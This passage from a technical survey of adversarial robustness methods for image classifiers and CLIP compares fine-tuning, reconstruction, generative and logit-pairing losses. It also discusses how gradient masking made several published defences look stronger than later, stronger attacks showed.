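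They compared seven methods on ViT-B/32, with a budget of 2/255 in both training and testing. The accuracies are averages over ImageNet and 15 other datasets:

| Method | What it keeps close to the original CLIP | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | | 65.60% | 0.35% |
| TeCoA | Nothing | 49.20% | 26.33% |
| TGA-ZSR | Text-guided attention maps | 52.57% | 29.32% |
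| FARE | Image vectors | 57.09% | 29.34% |
| QT-AFT | Image vectors, with captions as extra supervision | 56.07% | 29.86% |
| PMG-AFT | Predictions, alongside a label loss | 54.08% | 31.99% |
| AGFT | Predictions, in place of labels | 56.35% | 33.60% |
| TRAG | Image vectors, weighted by direction, alongside a label loss | 59.60% | 35.09% |

TeCoA may be at a disadvantage here. Its clean ImageNet accuracy is 55.66%, slightly below FARE's, although TeCoA trains on the ImageNet labels and FARE doesn't. When Schlarmann and colleagues retrained TeCoA on the same architecture at 1/255 with their own settings, its clean ImageNet accuracy rose from 54.6% to 70.3%. Retraining made much less difference on the zero-shot datasets.

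Apart from TRAG, the methods that match predictions have the highest robust accuracy, while FARE has the highest clean accuracy. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, found the same pattern within a single method. They fine-tuned CLIP on a million attacked images from the web, each with its own caption, and added two penalties. The penalty that compares the probabilities that each image matches each caption mainly improved robustness. The other penalty, which compares the image vectors, mainly improved clean accuracy.

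Cui and colleagues explain the difference in terms of direction. Let Δ be the gap between the new encoder's vector for an attacked image and the original encoder's vector for the clean one, with all vectors scaled to length 1. Matching the vectors gives the penalty ‖Δ‖², which treats all directions equally. Matching the predictions for two candidate texts with vectors s₁ and s₂ gives approximately

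p₁p₂ / (2τ²) · ( Δ · (s₁ − s₂) )²

where p₁ and p₂ are the original model's probabilities and τ is a constant called the temperature. This penalises only movement that changes which text fits better, so it avoids the problem with plain feature distance. But it ignores every direction that the candidate texts do not cover, and it weakens when the original model is confident. The product p₁p₂ is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5 and about 0.01 when they are 0.99 and 0.01.

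TRAG, the paper's method, searches for relevant directions beyond the candidate texts. It calculates how small changes to the input embeddings of known texts would move the text encoder's output. It puts a larger penalty on directions in which the output moves a lot, while keeping the total penalty weight fixed. Texts that fit the image better have more influence on the weighting.

TRAG's lead in the table is partly due to ImageNet, the dataset used for training. Without it, the lead over AGFT in robust accuracy shrinks from 1.5 points to 1.0, and the lead over FARE in clean accuracy shrinks from 2.5 to 1.7.

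Other successors change the training text or the class structure. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) builds its training attacks from richer descriptions instead of a fixed prompt and reports a better balance between clean and robust accuracy. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports an average robustness gain of 6.4% over FARE under 20-step PGD at 1/255.

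## Classifiers trained with label, generator and feature terms together

A purifier can train on all three terms while the classifier behind it stays fixed, as in the tests by Xu and colleagues. When one network uses the same weights to classify and reconstruct, the terms can help or hinder each other. The main example is CNN-F, a convolutional network with feedback. Huang and colleagues based it on a theory of human vision in which the brain compares what it sees with the output of an internal generative model.

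### The feedback loop in CNN-F

CNN-F classifies an image several times, and each pass corrects the features used in the one before:

1. The early layers turn the image into features h.
2. The later layers classify h and output logits. The network stores which units were active and which position had the highest value in each pooling step.
3. A generator runs the later layers in reverse, from the logits back to the early features. This gives a regenerated version g of h and of every layer in between.
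4. The network moves h a small step towards its regenerated version: h ← h + η(g − h).
5. The later layers classify the new h. Their own activations also move a small step towards the regenerated ones.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat a fixed number of times (two on CIFAR-10). The network then uses either the last logits or the average over all passes.

From the second pass on, the ReLU and pooling operations also depend on the feedback. Where the regenerated value is negative, the ReLU flips the sign of its input before setting negative values to zero as usual, and pooling takes the minimum instead of the maximum.

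The generator uses the classifier's weights in transposed form and has none of its own, so the reconstruction loss and the label loss update the same weights.

On CIFAR-10 the step size η is 0.1. If an attack raises a feature from 1.0 to 2.0 and the generator returns 1.2, the first correction lowers the feature to 1.92. Two corrections towards 1.2 close 19% of the gap at that layer, so much of the repair has to come from corrections at later layers.

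The loop also starts from logits that the attack may already have pushed towards the wrong class, in which case the generator could reinforce the mistake. Two design choices work against this. The generator receives all the logits instead of only the predicted class, so a correct class in second place still has some influence. And in adversarial training the target is always the clean features, even when the logits come from an attacked image. The full loss is

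L(x′) + 0.05 · L(x) + 0.1 · ‖g(x′) − h(x)‖² + 0.1 · Σₗ ‖gₗ(x′) − fₗ(x)‖²

where x′ is the attacked image, x is the clean one, L is cross-entropy and fₗ(x) are the clean activations at a later layer. The third part is the generator term and the last part serves as the feature term. Huang and colleagues added this last part to stabilise training, not specifically to increase robustness.

### CNN-F on CIFAR-10

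The comparison network is a small WideResNet (WRN-40-2) with adversarial training but no feedback. Huang and colleagues tested both networks at a budget of 8/255 and averaged the results over three runs. They used two attacks, PGD and SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the network's outputs instead of computing it by backpropagation.

| Test | Plain network | CNN-F, last pass | CNN-F, average of passes |
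|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 79.09% | 78.68% | 80.27% |
| PGD on the first pass | 42.31% | 48.90% | 48.72% |
| PGD through the whole loop | 42.31% | 49.35% | 55.02% |
| SPSA on the first pass | 66.61% | 68.75% | 71.56% |
| SPSA through the whole loop | 66.61% | 51.46% | 58.83% |
| Transfer from the plain network | | 66.19% | 67.09% |
| Lowest accuracy under any attack | 42.31% | 48.90% | 48.72% |

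The lowest accuracy rises by 6.6 points. On Fashion-MNIST, at a budget of 0.1, it rises from 77.09% to 78.34% with the last pass and 79.55% with the average.

The true gain may be smaller. AutoAttack counts an image as correct only if all its attacks fail, whereas the last row of the table gives the lowest of several separate accuracies. The stricter count would probably lower CNN-F's result more, because CNN-F was tested against more attacks. PGD through the whole loop was also weaker than PGD on the first pass alone, which suggests that the loop's gradients may be unreliable.

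Even if the gain is real, the experiment cannot show that any one loss caused it. CNN-F differs from the plain network in its feedback loop, activation functions, clean label term and both reconstruction losses. A network with the same loop but no reconstruction losses would have shown whether those losses matter.

The appendix varies the weight on the clean label term and the layer that the generator regenerates, but it never removes a loss. These are the results for the clean label weight, using the last pass:

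| Weight on clean label term | Clean accuracy | PGD, first pass | PGD, whole loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 78.68% | 48.90% | 49.35% |
| 0.1 | 78.19% | 47.65% | 56.93% |
| 0.5 | 82.14% | 45.98% | 59.16% |

Increasing the weight tenfold raises clean accuracy by 3.5 points and lowers accuracy under first-pass PGD by 2.9 points. The comparison may not be exact, because Huang and colleagues say they trained these networks with one iteration, but the first row repeats the result of the main network, which used two.

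The choice of layer also has a mixed effect. Regenerating the features of the fifth block instead of the third raises accuracy under first-pass PGD from 46.03% to 48.90%, but lowers accuracy from 60.48% to 49.35% when PGD attacks the whole loop. Still, every CNN-F setting in the appendix has higher accuracy in its worst test than the plain network does. With a clean label weight of 0.5 and averaged passes, CNN-F has 83.15% clean accuracy and 44.60% in its worst test, both higher than the plain network's.

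Properly separating the effects of the three terms would require training the same network with each of the seven combinations and testing every version with the same adaptive attack. The papers on CNN-F and the other joint methods covered here make only partial comparisons, the simplest of which adds a generator term to a label term.

### Adding reconstruction to a classifier

In *Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020) trained an MNIST network whose encoder fed both a classification layer and a decoder. They minimized cross-entropy plus λ times the squared reconstruction error, without adversarial training.

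| λ | FGSM, 20/255 | PGD, 20/255 | FGSM, 50/255 | PGD, 50/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.73% | 28.78% | 9.30% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 69.07% | 36.53% | 11.96% | 0.20% |
| 4 | 72.48% | 39.86% | 13.52% | 0.51% |

Reconstruction adds 11 points under PGD at the smaller budget, but almost nothing is left at 50/255, which is still below the usual MNIST budget of 0.3. The generator term therefore protects far less than a label term on attacked images, which Mądry and colleagues used to reach 89.3% at the full 0.3.

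Kim and colleagues suggest that reconstruction helps because it needs no labels. An attack exploits class information, and features that must also describe the rest of the image depend less on that information. Values of λ above 4 lowered robust accuracy, probably because reconstruction then took priority over classification.

They also put a separately trained autoencoder in front of a classifier and let the attacker use gradients through both. The autoencoder raised an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy under PGD at 5/255 from 2.58% to 5.14%. With a PGD-trained classifier, it lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 but raised it on MNIST.

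Kim and colleagues suggest that gradient size could explain the difference, since they say the autoencoder made the gradients larger on CIFAR-10 and smaller on MNIST. But their table lists larger gradients on both datasets.

A simpler explanation is that the PGD-trained classifier had learned to resist changes to the original images but not to the autoencoder's less detailed versions of them. Training the two parts together might avoid this problem, so the experiment provides little evidence about joint training.

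#### Using reconstruction to check the answer

*A Robust Classification-autoencoder to Defend Outliers and Adversaries* (Yu and Gao, 2021) also uses the decoder after training, to check the classifier's answer. The encoder has a separate block of outputs for each class, and the block with the largest sum determines the provisional label. The decoder then reconstructs the image from that block alone. If an attack makes the encoder encode a 7 as a 9, the decoder should output something like a 9, which won't match the input.

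The network accepts its predicted label if the reconstruction is close to the input and rejects the image if the reconstruction is far from it. If the distance is in between, the network reconstructs the image from every class's block and accepts the label only if that label's reconstruction is closest to the input. In the adversarial version of the loss, the label term uses the attacked image, and the decoder is trained to restore the clean image from both the clean and the attacked input.

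On clean MNIST images, the network labelled 98.64% correctly and 0.43% incorrectly, and rejected the other 0.93%. A 30-step PGD attack with a step size of 0.01 succeeded on 22% of images, compared with 55% for an adversarially trained network. That baseline is much weaker than the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues.

These success rates are not comparable with ordinary robust error, because Yu and Gao do not count rejected images as errors. In their example with 10-step PGD, the attack fooled the encoder on about 35% of images. The network rejected 73.3% of these and mislabeled the rest, so the success rate was 9.35%. Without the option to reject, accuracy would have been about 65%. The results table lists a success rate of 3% for the same attack, and 6% for adversarial training, so whether their method did better than adversarial training depends on which figure is correct.

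The PGD attack also targeted only the encoder. An adaptive attacker would look for a change that produces both a wrong label and a matching reconstruction.

Another version of the network returns a list of plausible labels. Under attack, the list included the correct digit at least 96% of the time, but it contained about three or four of the ten digits on average.

### ATGAN and Rob-GAN

*Improving Global Adversarial Robustness Generalization With Adversarially Trained GAN* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2021) introduces ATGAN, which places a restoring generator in front of a classifier and trains both against attacks on the whole chain. Because these attacks take the generator into account, ATGAN avoids a weakness of purifiers trained on stored attack images.

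The classifier is also the GAN's discriminator, with one output that predicts the class and another that distinguishes clean images from restored ones. The generator's loss combines the label loss, a term for how well its images pass as clean, and the distance between restored and clean images at the first layer of a separate pretrained network. This distance is both a generator term and a feature term.

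On CIFAR-10, a plain ResNet-18 was more accurate than ATGAN at every test budget when both networks were trained at 8/255. When both were trained at 2/255, ATGAN was more accurate at every test budget, with 67.8% against 60.4% at a test budget of 8/255.

The second result is suspicious because a network trained at 2/255 would not normally do better at 8/255 than one trained at 8/255. The ATGAN trained at 8/255 had only 58.8% accuracy in the same test, and 56.0% when Wang and colleagues increased the attack from 7 to 1,000 steps. They did not run the longer attack on the network trained at 2/255, where it would have been most useful.

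The problem is clearer on MNIST, where a plain network trained at a budget of 0.3 had 99.9% accuracy under attack at 0.3 but only 85.7% at 0.15. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can make any change allowed at 0.15, so the true accuracy at 0.3 is at most 85.7%. A likely explanation is the attack's step size of 1, the full range of a pixel. Every step pushed pixels to the edge of the budget, so PGD behaved much like repeated FGSM.

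ATGAN does best on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. With training and testing at 8/255, its accuracy was 68.0%, compared with 57.9% for a plain DenseNet. Under the 1,000-step attack, ATGAN's accuracy was still 64.2%. Wang and colleagues never test ATGAN with one of its losses removed, so the cause of this gain is unclear.

*Rob-GAN* (Liu and Hsieh, 2018) uses a generator to make additional training images for each class, not to restore attacked images. The classifier starts as the GAN's discriminator and continues training on attacked versions of real and generated images. Rob-GAN has no generator term in the usual sense, because no loss compares a generated image with a clean original, but its generator does supply data for the label term.

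The motivation for adding a generator is that adversarial training protects training images much better than new ones. Liu and Hsieh found that the loss gradient stayed small at training images but kept growing at test images, which made test images easier to attack. A generator can fill some of the space between training images.

The extra images raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a strong PGD attack from 29.6% to 36.4%. On 143 ImageNet classes at 64 × 64 resolution, clean accuracy rose from 20.05% to 32.4%, and robust accuracy at a budget of about 4/255 rose from 8.32% to 13.7%. Liu and Hsieh tested only with PGD, but later record results on CIFAR-10, which used synthetic images and were measured with AutoAttack, also suggest that such images improve robustness.

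### Classifiers that also generate images

The newest joint methods have no separate generator. They build on the joint energy-based model, or JEM, from 2019, which gives a second meaning to a classifier's logits. The energy of an image is

E(x) = −log Σᵧ exp( fᵧ(x) )

where fᵧ(x) is the logit for class y. Low energy means that the network treats x as a typical image.

A classifier can represent energy and class probabilities separately because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The logits (5, 1, 1) and (2, −2, −2) both give the first class a probability of 0.96, but the energies are −5.04 and −2.04. The label term determines the differences between logits, so their overall level can represent how typical the image is.

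JEM lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images it generates. To generate an image, it starts from a rough or random one and follows the energy gradient downwards, adding noise at each step. No step reconstructs a particular clean image, so this generative loss is not strictly a generator term. But it serves a similar purpose because it teaches the network what clean images look like.

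The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. It compares the features that a separate network extracts from generated and real images, and lower values are better.

#### EB-JDAT and its ablation

JEM has little robustness of its own. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, measured 92.90% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 4.28% under AutoAttack. They noticed that attacks raised the energy of an image much more in JEM than in adversarially trained networks. Their method, EB-JDAT, combines three gradients:

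- h₁ lowers the energy of clean images and raises that of generated ones, as in JEM.
- h₂ reduces the energy gap between each clean image and its attacked version.
- h₃ is the gradient of the cross-entropy label term.

Since energy is computed from the logits, h₂ is a kind of feature term that compares one number per image. It cannot provide robustness without the label term, because an attack that changes the logits from (5, 1) to (1, 5) changes the predicted class but leaves the energy the same.

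Jiang and colleagues tested four sets of weights on CIFAR-10, using a WideResNet-28-10 and a budget of 8/255:

| Weight of h₁ (generative) | Weight of h₂ (energy gap) | Weight of h₃ (label) | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | FID | Training collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 88.95% | 62.96% | 173.53 | Epoch 41 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 89.84% | 64.69% | 42.57 | No |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 90.39% | 64.09% | 40.12 | No |
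| 1 | 1 | 1 | 90.37% | 64.61% | 39.67 | No |

Adding the energy-gap term raises robust accuracy by 1.7 points, greatly improves the images and prevents the collapse. Adding the generative term then raises clean accuracy by half a point and improves FID by 2.9, but leaves robust accuracy almost unchanged. The table has no row with only the label and generative terms, so it can't show whether the generative term would have a larger effect without h₂.

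The label term alone, in the first row of the ablation, does surprisingly well. Jiang and colleagues list competing methods for this architecture that use no extra data, and the best of them reaches 55.52% under AutoAttack. The label term alone is 7.4 points above that, and the full method is 9.1 points above it. Most of the advantage must therefore come from something other than the two energy terms, perhaps the training attack or other settings.

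A second version of EB-JDAT, built on a different JEM variant, has 90.37% clean accuracy and 66.12% under AutoAttack. The paper's introduction gives its AutoAttack accuracy as 68.76%, but the results table lists that figure as its accuracy under 20-step PGD.

Two further tests raise doubts about these numbers. FAB, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, follows gradients towards the nearest decision boundary. It left accuracy at 90.52%, about the same as on clean images, which suggests that it could not use the gradients properly. The strongest of the four attacks lowered accuracy to 64.46%, and Square, the one that needs no gradients, lowered it to 70.72%.

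The other test used PGD images transferred from an adversarially trained network, and accuracy fell to 39.06%. This would be an upper limit on robust accuracy if the perturbation budget was also 8/255. The budget was probably larger, because a TRADES network had 56.10% accuracy under a direct PGD attack but only 22.57% in this test.

#### Dual adversarial training

JEM's training often becomes unstable, which has kept it to small images. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*, made it more stable by using PGD for the generative part as well. Their loss for one step is

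L(x′, y) − log σ(−E(x)) − log( 1 − σ(−E(v)) )

The first part is the usual label loss on an attacked image x′. The other two parts train the network to give low energy to a real image x and high energy to a contrast image v. In these parts, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

To make v, the method starts from an unrelated photograph, picks a class and takes T gradient steps that raise the logit of that class. With more steps, v becomes harder to distinguish from a real member of the class. The same procedure generates images after training.

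Training has two stages. The first is ordinary adversarial training, which can be skipped by starting from an existing robust network. The second adds the generative loss briefly, for less than one epoch with most of the ImageNet networks. Batch normalisation statistics stay fixed in this stage, because updating them made the generative loss oscillate.

The results below use AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR and 3.0 for ImageNet:

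| Dataset and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | Label term only | 92.43% | 75.73% | 28.41 |
| | Dual, T = 40 | 91.92% | 75.75% | 9.12 |
| | Dual, T = 50 | 90.72% | 74.65% | 7.57 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | Label term only | 72.16% | 47.78% | 23.59 |
| | Dual, T = 45 | 65.76% | 45.94% | 10.73 |
| | Dual, T = 50 | 60.12% | 42.55% | 9.53 |
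| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Label term only | 64.91% | 39.96% | 15.12 |
| | Dual, T = 15 | 61.31% | 39.96% | 6.87 |
| | Dual, T = 30 | 55.96% | 37.14% | 5.28 |

The generative loss makes the images much better but does not make the classifier more robust. At best, robust accuracy stays the same while clean accuracy falls. The generative term also had almost no effect on robustness in the EB-JDAT ablation.

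A larger ImageNet network, ConvNeXt-L, seems to be an exception, because its robust accuracy rose from 33.38% to 56.40%. Most of the increase probably came from training on the same kind of attack as the test, since the second stage and the test used L2 attacks, while the first stage used L-infinity attacks.

The label term helps the generative one. Yin and colleagues tracked the gradient of the correct class's logit during the second stage on ImageNet. The gradient stayed bounded when the label term used attacked images, but grew by orders of magnitude when it used clean ones. Training of this kind would normally need an additional penalty to control the gradient.

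### How the weights trade accuracy, robustness and image quality

Loss weights from different papers aren't directly comparable, because the losses have different scales. If a reconstruction is off by 0.1 at each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the squared error is 0.01 when averaged over the pixels and 7.84 when summed. The weight of 0.1 in CNN-F could therefore have a stronger effect than the weight of 4 in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

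The effect of a weight also depends on whether the two losses pull the shared weights in the same direction. Let the total loss be a · L + b · R, where L is the label loss and R is a generator or feature loss. A small training step of size η changes the label loss by approximately

−η · ( a · ‖∇L‖² + b · ∇L·∇R )

R helps lower the label loss if the dot product ∇L·∇R is positive, but slows its decrease and can even raise it if the dot product is negative. Suppose a is 1, ∇L has length 1, ∇R has length 2 and the dot product is −0.6. The label loss then falls at 40% of its usual rate when b = 1 and rises when b = 2.

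Yin and colleagues show that the label and generative losses in dual adversarial training reach their optimum together, given unlimited data, a large enough network and a perfect attack. At that optimum, every real image has zero energy, and each logit equals the logarithm of that class's true probability. The label loss sets the differences between the logits, and the generative loss sets their overall level.

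In real networks, which have limited capacity, image quality and accuracy conflict. On CIFAR-100, adding the generative loss with T = 45 steps improves FID by 12.9 and lowers robust accuracy by 1.8 points. Raising T to 50 improves FID by only 1.2 more, but lowers robust accuracy by a further 3.4 points and clean accuracy by 5.6. The number of steps thus works much like a weight on the generative loss, and the last improvements in image quality reduce accuracy the most. Yin and colleagues also chose the second-stage checkpoint with the best FID, which favours image quality over accuracy.

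The losses can also use different versions of the training images. As with diffusion models, strong augmentation suits classification but makes the generated images worse, so Yin and colleagues augment images strongly for the label term and only slightly for the generative loss. On CIFAR-10, removing augmentation from only the generative loss reduced robust accuracy.

A larger network can improve clean accuracy, robust accuracy and image quality together. On ImageNet, a WideResNet-50-4 with T = 30 had 64.45% clean accuracy, 45.84% robust accuracy and an FID of 6.23. The ResNet-50 with T = 15 was worse on all three measures, although its shorter search placed less emphasis on image quality. The WideResNet has 223 million weights and the ResNet has 26 million, so the losses may have conflicted less over shared weights in the larger network.

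## Why some combinations fail against gradient attacks

A network can have a low training loss and still lose nearly all its accuracy under a gradient attack, for three main reasons. Training may not have included a search for inputs that change the label. An added loss term may have distorted the gradients, so attacks fail even though harmful inputs remain. Or researchers may have tested the defence with an attack that ignored part of it. These problems often occur together, because an attack too weak to test a defence is also too weak to use in training.

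### Training without a search for the worst case

A loss term trains a network only on the images used to compute it. If those images are made with random noise or a weak attack, the network can learn to handle them and remain vulnerable to other perturbations within the same size limit. This probably explains why the noise-based method in the TRADES comparison had only 0.15% robust accuracy, although it penalised much the same difference between outputs as TRADES.

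A feature loss does not make up for training on weak attacks. Cascade adversarial training (2018) attacks one network with a many-step attack and adds the resulting images to the training set of a second network. The second network otherwise trains only on one-step attacks, with an extra loss that keeps its clean and attacked logits close. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reports that its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 16% with a budget of 0.015, compared with over 70% for PGD training. The paper found no sign of gradient masking and attributes the low accuracy to a lack of robustness, which the method's designers had also reported after a strong attack.

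The training attack can also miss images that would change the prediction. Feature scattering searches for images whose features are far from those of clean images, without using the label. Suppose a network has one feature for shape and one for colour, and only shape affects the predicted class. The correct class leads by 1. Within the budget, an attacker can lower the shape feature by 1.2 or raise the colour feature by 3. Maximising the feature distance changes the colour and leaves the prediction the same, whereas raising the label loss changes the shape and flips the prediction.

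Feature scattering, which searches for adversarial training examples by feature distance, looked much more robust in its original tests than it later did under AutoAttack. This kind of search does not always fail, because FARE used a similar one to make CLIP much more robust.

Even training against a strong attack protects a network only up to the attack budget used in training. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained small Fashion-MNIST networks on an equal mix of label losses from clean and attacked images, using 20-step PGD for the attacks. A network trained at a budget of 0.1 had 72.98% accuracy at that budget. At 0.2, its accuracy was only 8.35%, compared with 68.24% for a network trained at 0.2.

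### How gradient masking works

A defence masks gradients if following them does not lead an attack to harmful inputs. Sometimes a network learns this during training. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows necessarily from a defence's design, and they describe three forms:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the defence rounds pixel values.
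- Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the defence makes random choices.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients become too small or too large to use, usually because the defence runs a network many times in a row.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, and found obfuscated gradients in seven. Its attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

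The linear classifier with 10,000 pixels shows how masking can hide a weakness without changing it. Each weight is +0.01 or −0.01, and the image has a score s of 1. If s is the difference between two logits, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇ₓL = −(1 − p) · w, where p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

Here p is 0.73, so the gradient is small but usable, and FGSM works as before.

Multiplying both logits by 200 leaves every prediction unchanged, but it raises the score to 200 and shrinks 1 − p to about 10⁻⁸⁷. 32-bit arithmetic cannot store a positive number that small, so the computed gradient is exactly zero. FGSM uses the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so it leaves the image unchanged. PGD also stalls if it starts from the clean image. A random start within a budget of 0.03 typically moves the score by only 3 or 4 out of 200, so the gradient remains zero.

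The image is still just as easy to attack. Moving each pixel by 0.0101 in the harmful direction lowers the score by

200 × 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.0101 = 202

The score falls to −2 and the label flips. But an FGSM test would count the image as robust at any budget, even one large enough to turn the image grey.

Two simple changes to the attack expose the problem. The attacker can maximise the difference between the logits instead of the cross-entropy, since that difference has a gradient of normal size. Or the attacker can compute the perturbation on the original classifier and apply it to the scaled one.

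Masking can also weaken adversarial training, because the training attack follows the same misleading gradients. Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. Combined with adversarial training, it appeared to have 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Adversarial images transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network lowered accuracy to 67%, which was a warning sign of masking. Athalye and colleagues then lowered it to 30% using BPDA, with a smooth approximation of the encoding in the backward pass. Adversarial training without the encoding had about 50%, so the encoding had made the network less robust, apparently because the network had trained against a weak attack.

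### Adversarial logit pairing: the claim and the re-evaluation

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, wanted to make adversarial training work on ImageNet. Ordinary adversarial training gives a clean image and its attacked version the same label, but nothing in the loss indicates that the two are more alike than any other pair from that class. Adversarial logit pairing, or ALP, adds this information through a feature term on the logits:

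J + λ · average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²

J is the label loss on a mixture of clean and attacked images, f gives the logits, and λ sets the weight of the pairing term.

ALP's gain on ImageNet seemed very large. At a budget of 16/255, reported accuracy rose from 3.9% with adversarial training alone to 27.9% with ALP. Accuracy rose only modestly on smaller datasets, from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN.

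The ImageNet tests used targeted attacks, which try to produce one particular wrong class, so a network that resists them may still fail when any wrong class counts as success. The attacks also took at most 10 steps of at most 2/255 each, so they could move a pixel by at most 20/255. The allowed range is 32/255 wide, so an attack that starts at a random point in it cannot always reach the opposite end.

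*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) tested an ImageNet network released by the ALP team. Increasing the number of PGD steps from the released code's default of 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, a targeted attack produced the chosen wrong class for 98.6% of images and lowered accuracy to 0.6%. An untargeted attack lowered it to 0.1%. An ordinary network also had roughly 0% accuracy at this budget.

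Plots of the loss around individual images help explain the difference. Near the clean image, the ALP network's loss was sometimes lower and bumpier than an ordinary network's. PGD needed more steps to find an adversarial image but still found one, so ALP had slowed the attack without making the network more robust.

Engstrom and colleagues also point out that ALP departs from the min-max problem. Part of its loss applies to clean images, and its training attack lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class instead of raising the loss for the correct one. These choices don't necessarily cause gradient masking, but they weaken the connection between training and the worst case.

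Kannan and colleagues accepted the re-evaluation's finding for the released network but said that the results in their paper came from other, unreleased networks. The re-evaluation therefore did not directly test the network behind the 27.9% figure. It also did not test ALP combined with a label term on attacked images, the version that the original paper mainly recommends.

### Comparing combinations of logit losses

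Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, filled much of this gap by training networks with different combinations of losses and attacking them all in the same way. They included two methods from the ALP paper that need less computation than ALP. Clean logit pairing penalises the difference between the logits of two randomly chosen clean images, which usually belong to different classes. Logit squeezing penalises large logits. Both methods add Gaussian noise in training but use no attacked images.

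The table compares a standard PGD attack from one starting point with a much stronger version. On MNIST, the budget is 0.3, and the strong attack takes 200 steps from each of 10,000 starting points. On CIFAR-10, the budget is 16/255, twice the usual size, and the strong attack takes 400 steps from each of 100 starting points.

| Training losses | MNIST, standard | MNIST, strong | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, strong |
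|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean label | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean label + clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Clean label + logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Clean label + ALP | 96.0% | 88.9% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Clean and attacked label | 95.6% | 88.2% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| Clean and attacked label + ALP | 97.2% | 89.9% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| Attacked label | 95.2% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
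| Attacked label + ALP | 96.6% | 85.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

The two methods that never train on attacked images lose nearly all their apparent robustness in the strong test. On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing has the highest accuracy in the standard test but almost none in the strong one.

ALP behaves differently because its feature term uses attacked images. Even without a label term on those images, it keeps 88.9% accuracy on MNIST. Adding it to a label term on attacked images changes accuracy under the strong attack by between −2.3 and +3.2 points. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images and has a sampling error of about one point, so the evidence that ALP adds a benefit is weak. Mosbach and colleagues add that a distorted loss surface could explain even the gains.

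The MNIST result also does not hold on harder images. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the accuracy of a network released by the ALP team fell from 31.8% under a 10-step attack to 3.6% under the strong attack. A network trained only on attacked images reached 16.3% under the strong attack. Adding ALP raised this to 16.5% but lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 41.2% to 37.0%.

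These experiments give mixed support to the criticism of targeted training attacks. Switching from targeted to untargeted attacks in training raised robust accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 9.4% to 17.9% when half the training images were clean and half were attacked, but lowered it from 16.3% to 12.5% when all were attacked. In the second case, clean accuracy also fell to 19.6%, so the stronger untargeted attack may have made the task too hard for the network to learn.

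Starting points matter because the loss can have many local peaks, where PGD gets stuck. For some MNIST images, only a few of the 10,000 starts led to a loss high enough to guarantee an error. If one start in a thousand works, a single run has a 0.1% chance of success, but 10,000 runs are almost certain to succeed at least once.

An attack that needs no backpropagation can also get stuck at a local peak. SPSA, which estimates its gradients, left the logit-squeezing network with 54.1% accuracy on MNIST, while strong PGD left it with 5.0%. SPSA ran from only one starting point, and an estimated gradient leads to the same local peaks as an exact one.

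### Defences that attacks did not fully cover

The denoiser of Liao and colleagues won first place in a 2017 competition on adversarial defences, but its published tests used attacks computed without it. Athalye and Carlini used unmodified PGD to attack the denoiser and classifier together. This lowered ImageNet accuracy to 0% at a budget of 4/255, and could also make the system output any chosen class for every image tested.

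The denoiser failed because its training had never included attacks on the denoiser itself. Gradient masking was not involved, since the denoiser is a differentiable network with no randomness and its gradients were available.

#### Generators that search for a clean image

Defense-GAN masks gradients. Alirezaei and Tasdizen (2022) explain in *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion* that many different inputs have the same nearest image among those the generator can produce. A small change to the input often leaves that nearest image almost unchanged. Backpropagation multiplies the classifier's gradient by this near-zero rate of change, so hardly any gradient reaches the pixels.

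The gradient vanishes mainly for changes that move an image away from what the generator can produce, so an attacker can look among the generator's own images. Athalye and colleagues found generated images that were close to real MNIST digits but fooled the classifier. If Defense-GAN searched perfectly for the generated image closest to its input, it would return these images unchanged, so in principle it offers no protection against them.

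In practice, the search is imperfect and alters some images. Under a small L2 budget, a BPDA attack succeeded on 45% of images, leaving 55% accuracy. The 98.8% in the original paper came from a different attack and norm, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Part of the remaining robustness comes from errors in the search, so a better search could weaken the defence.

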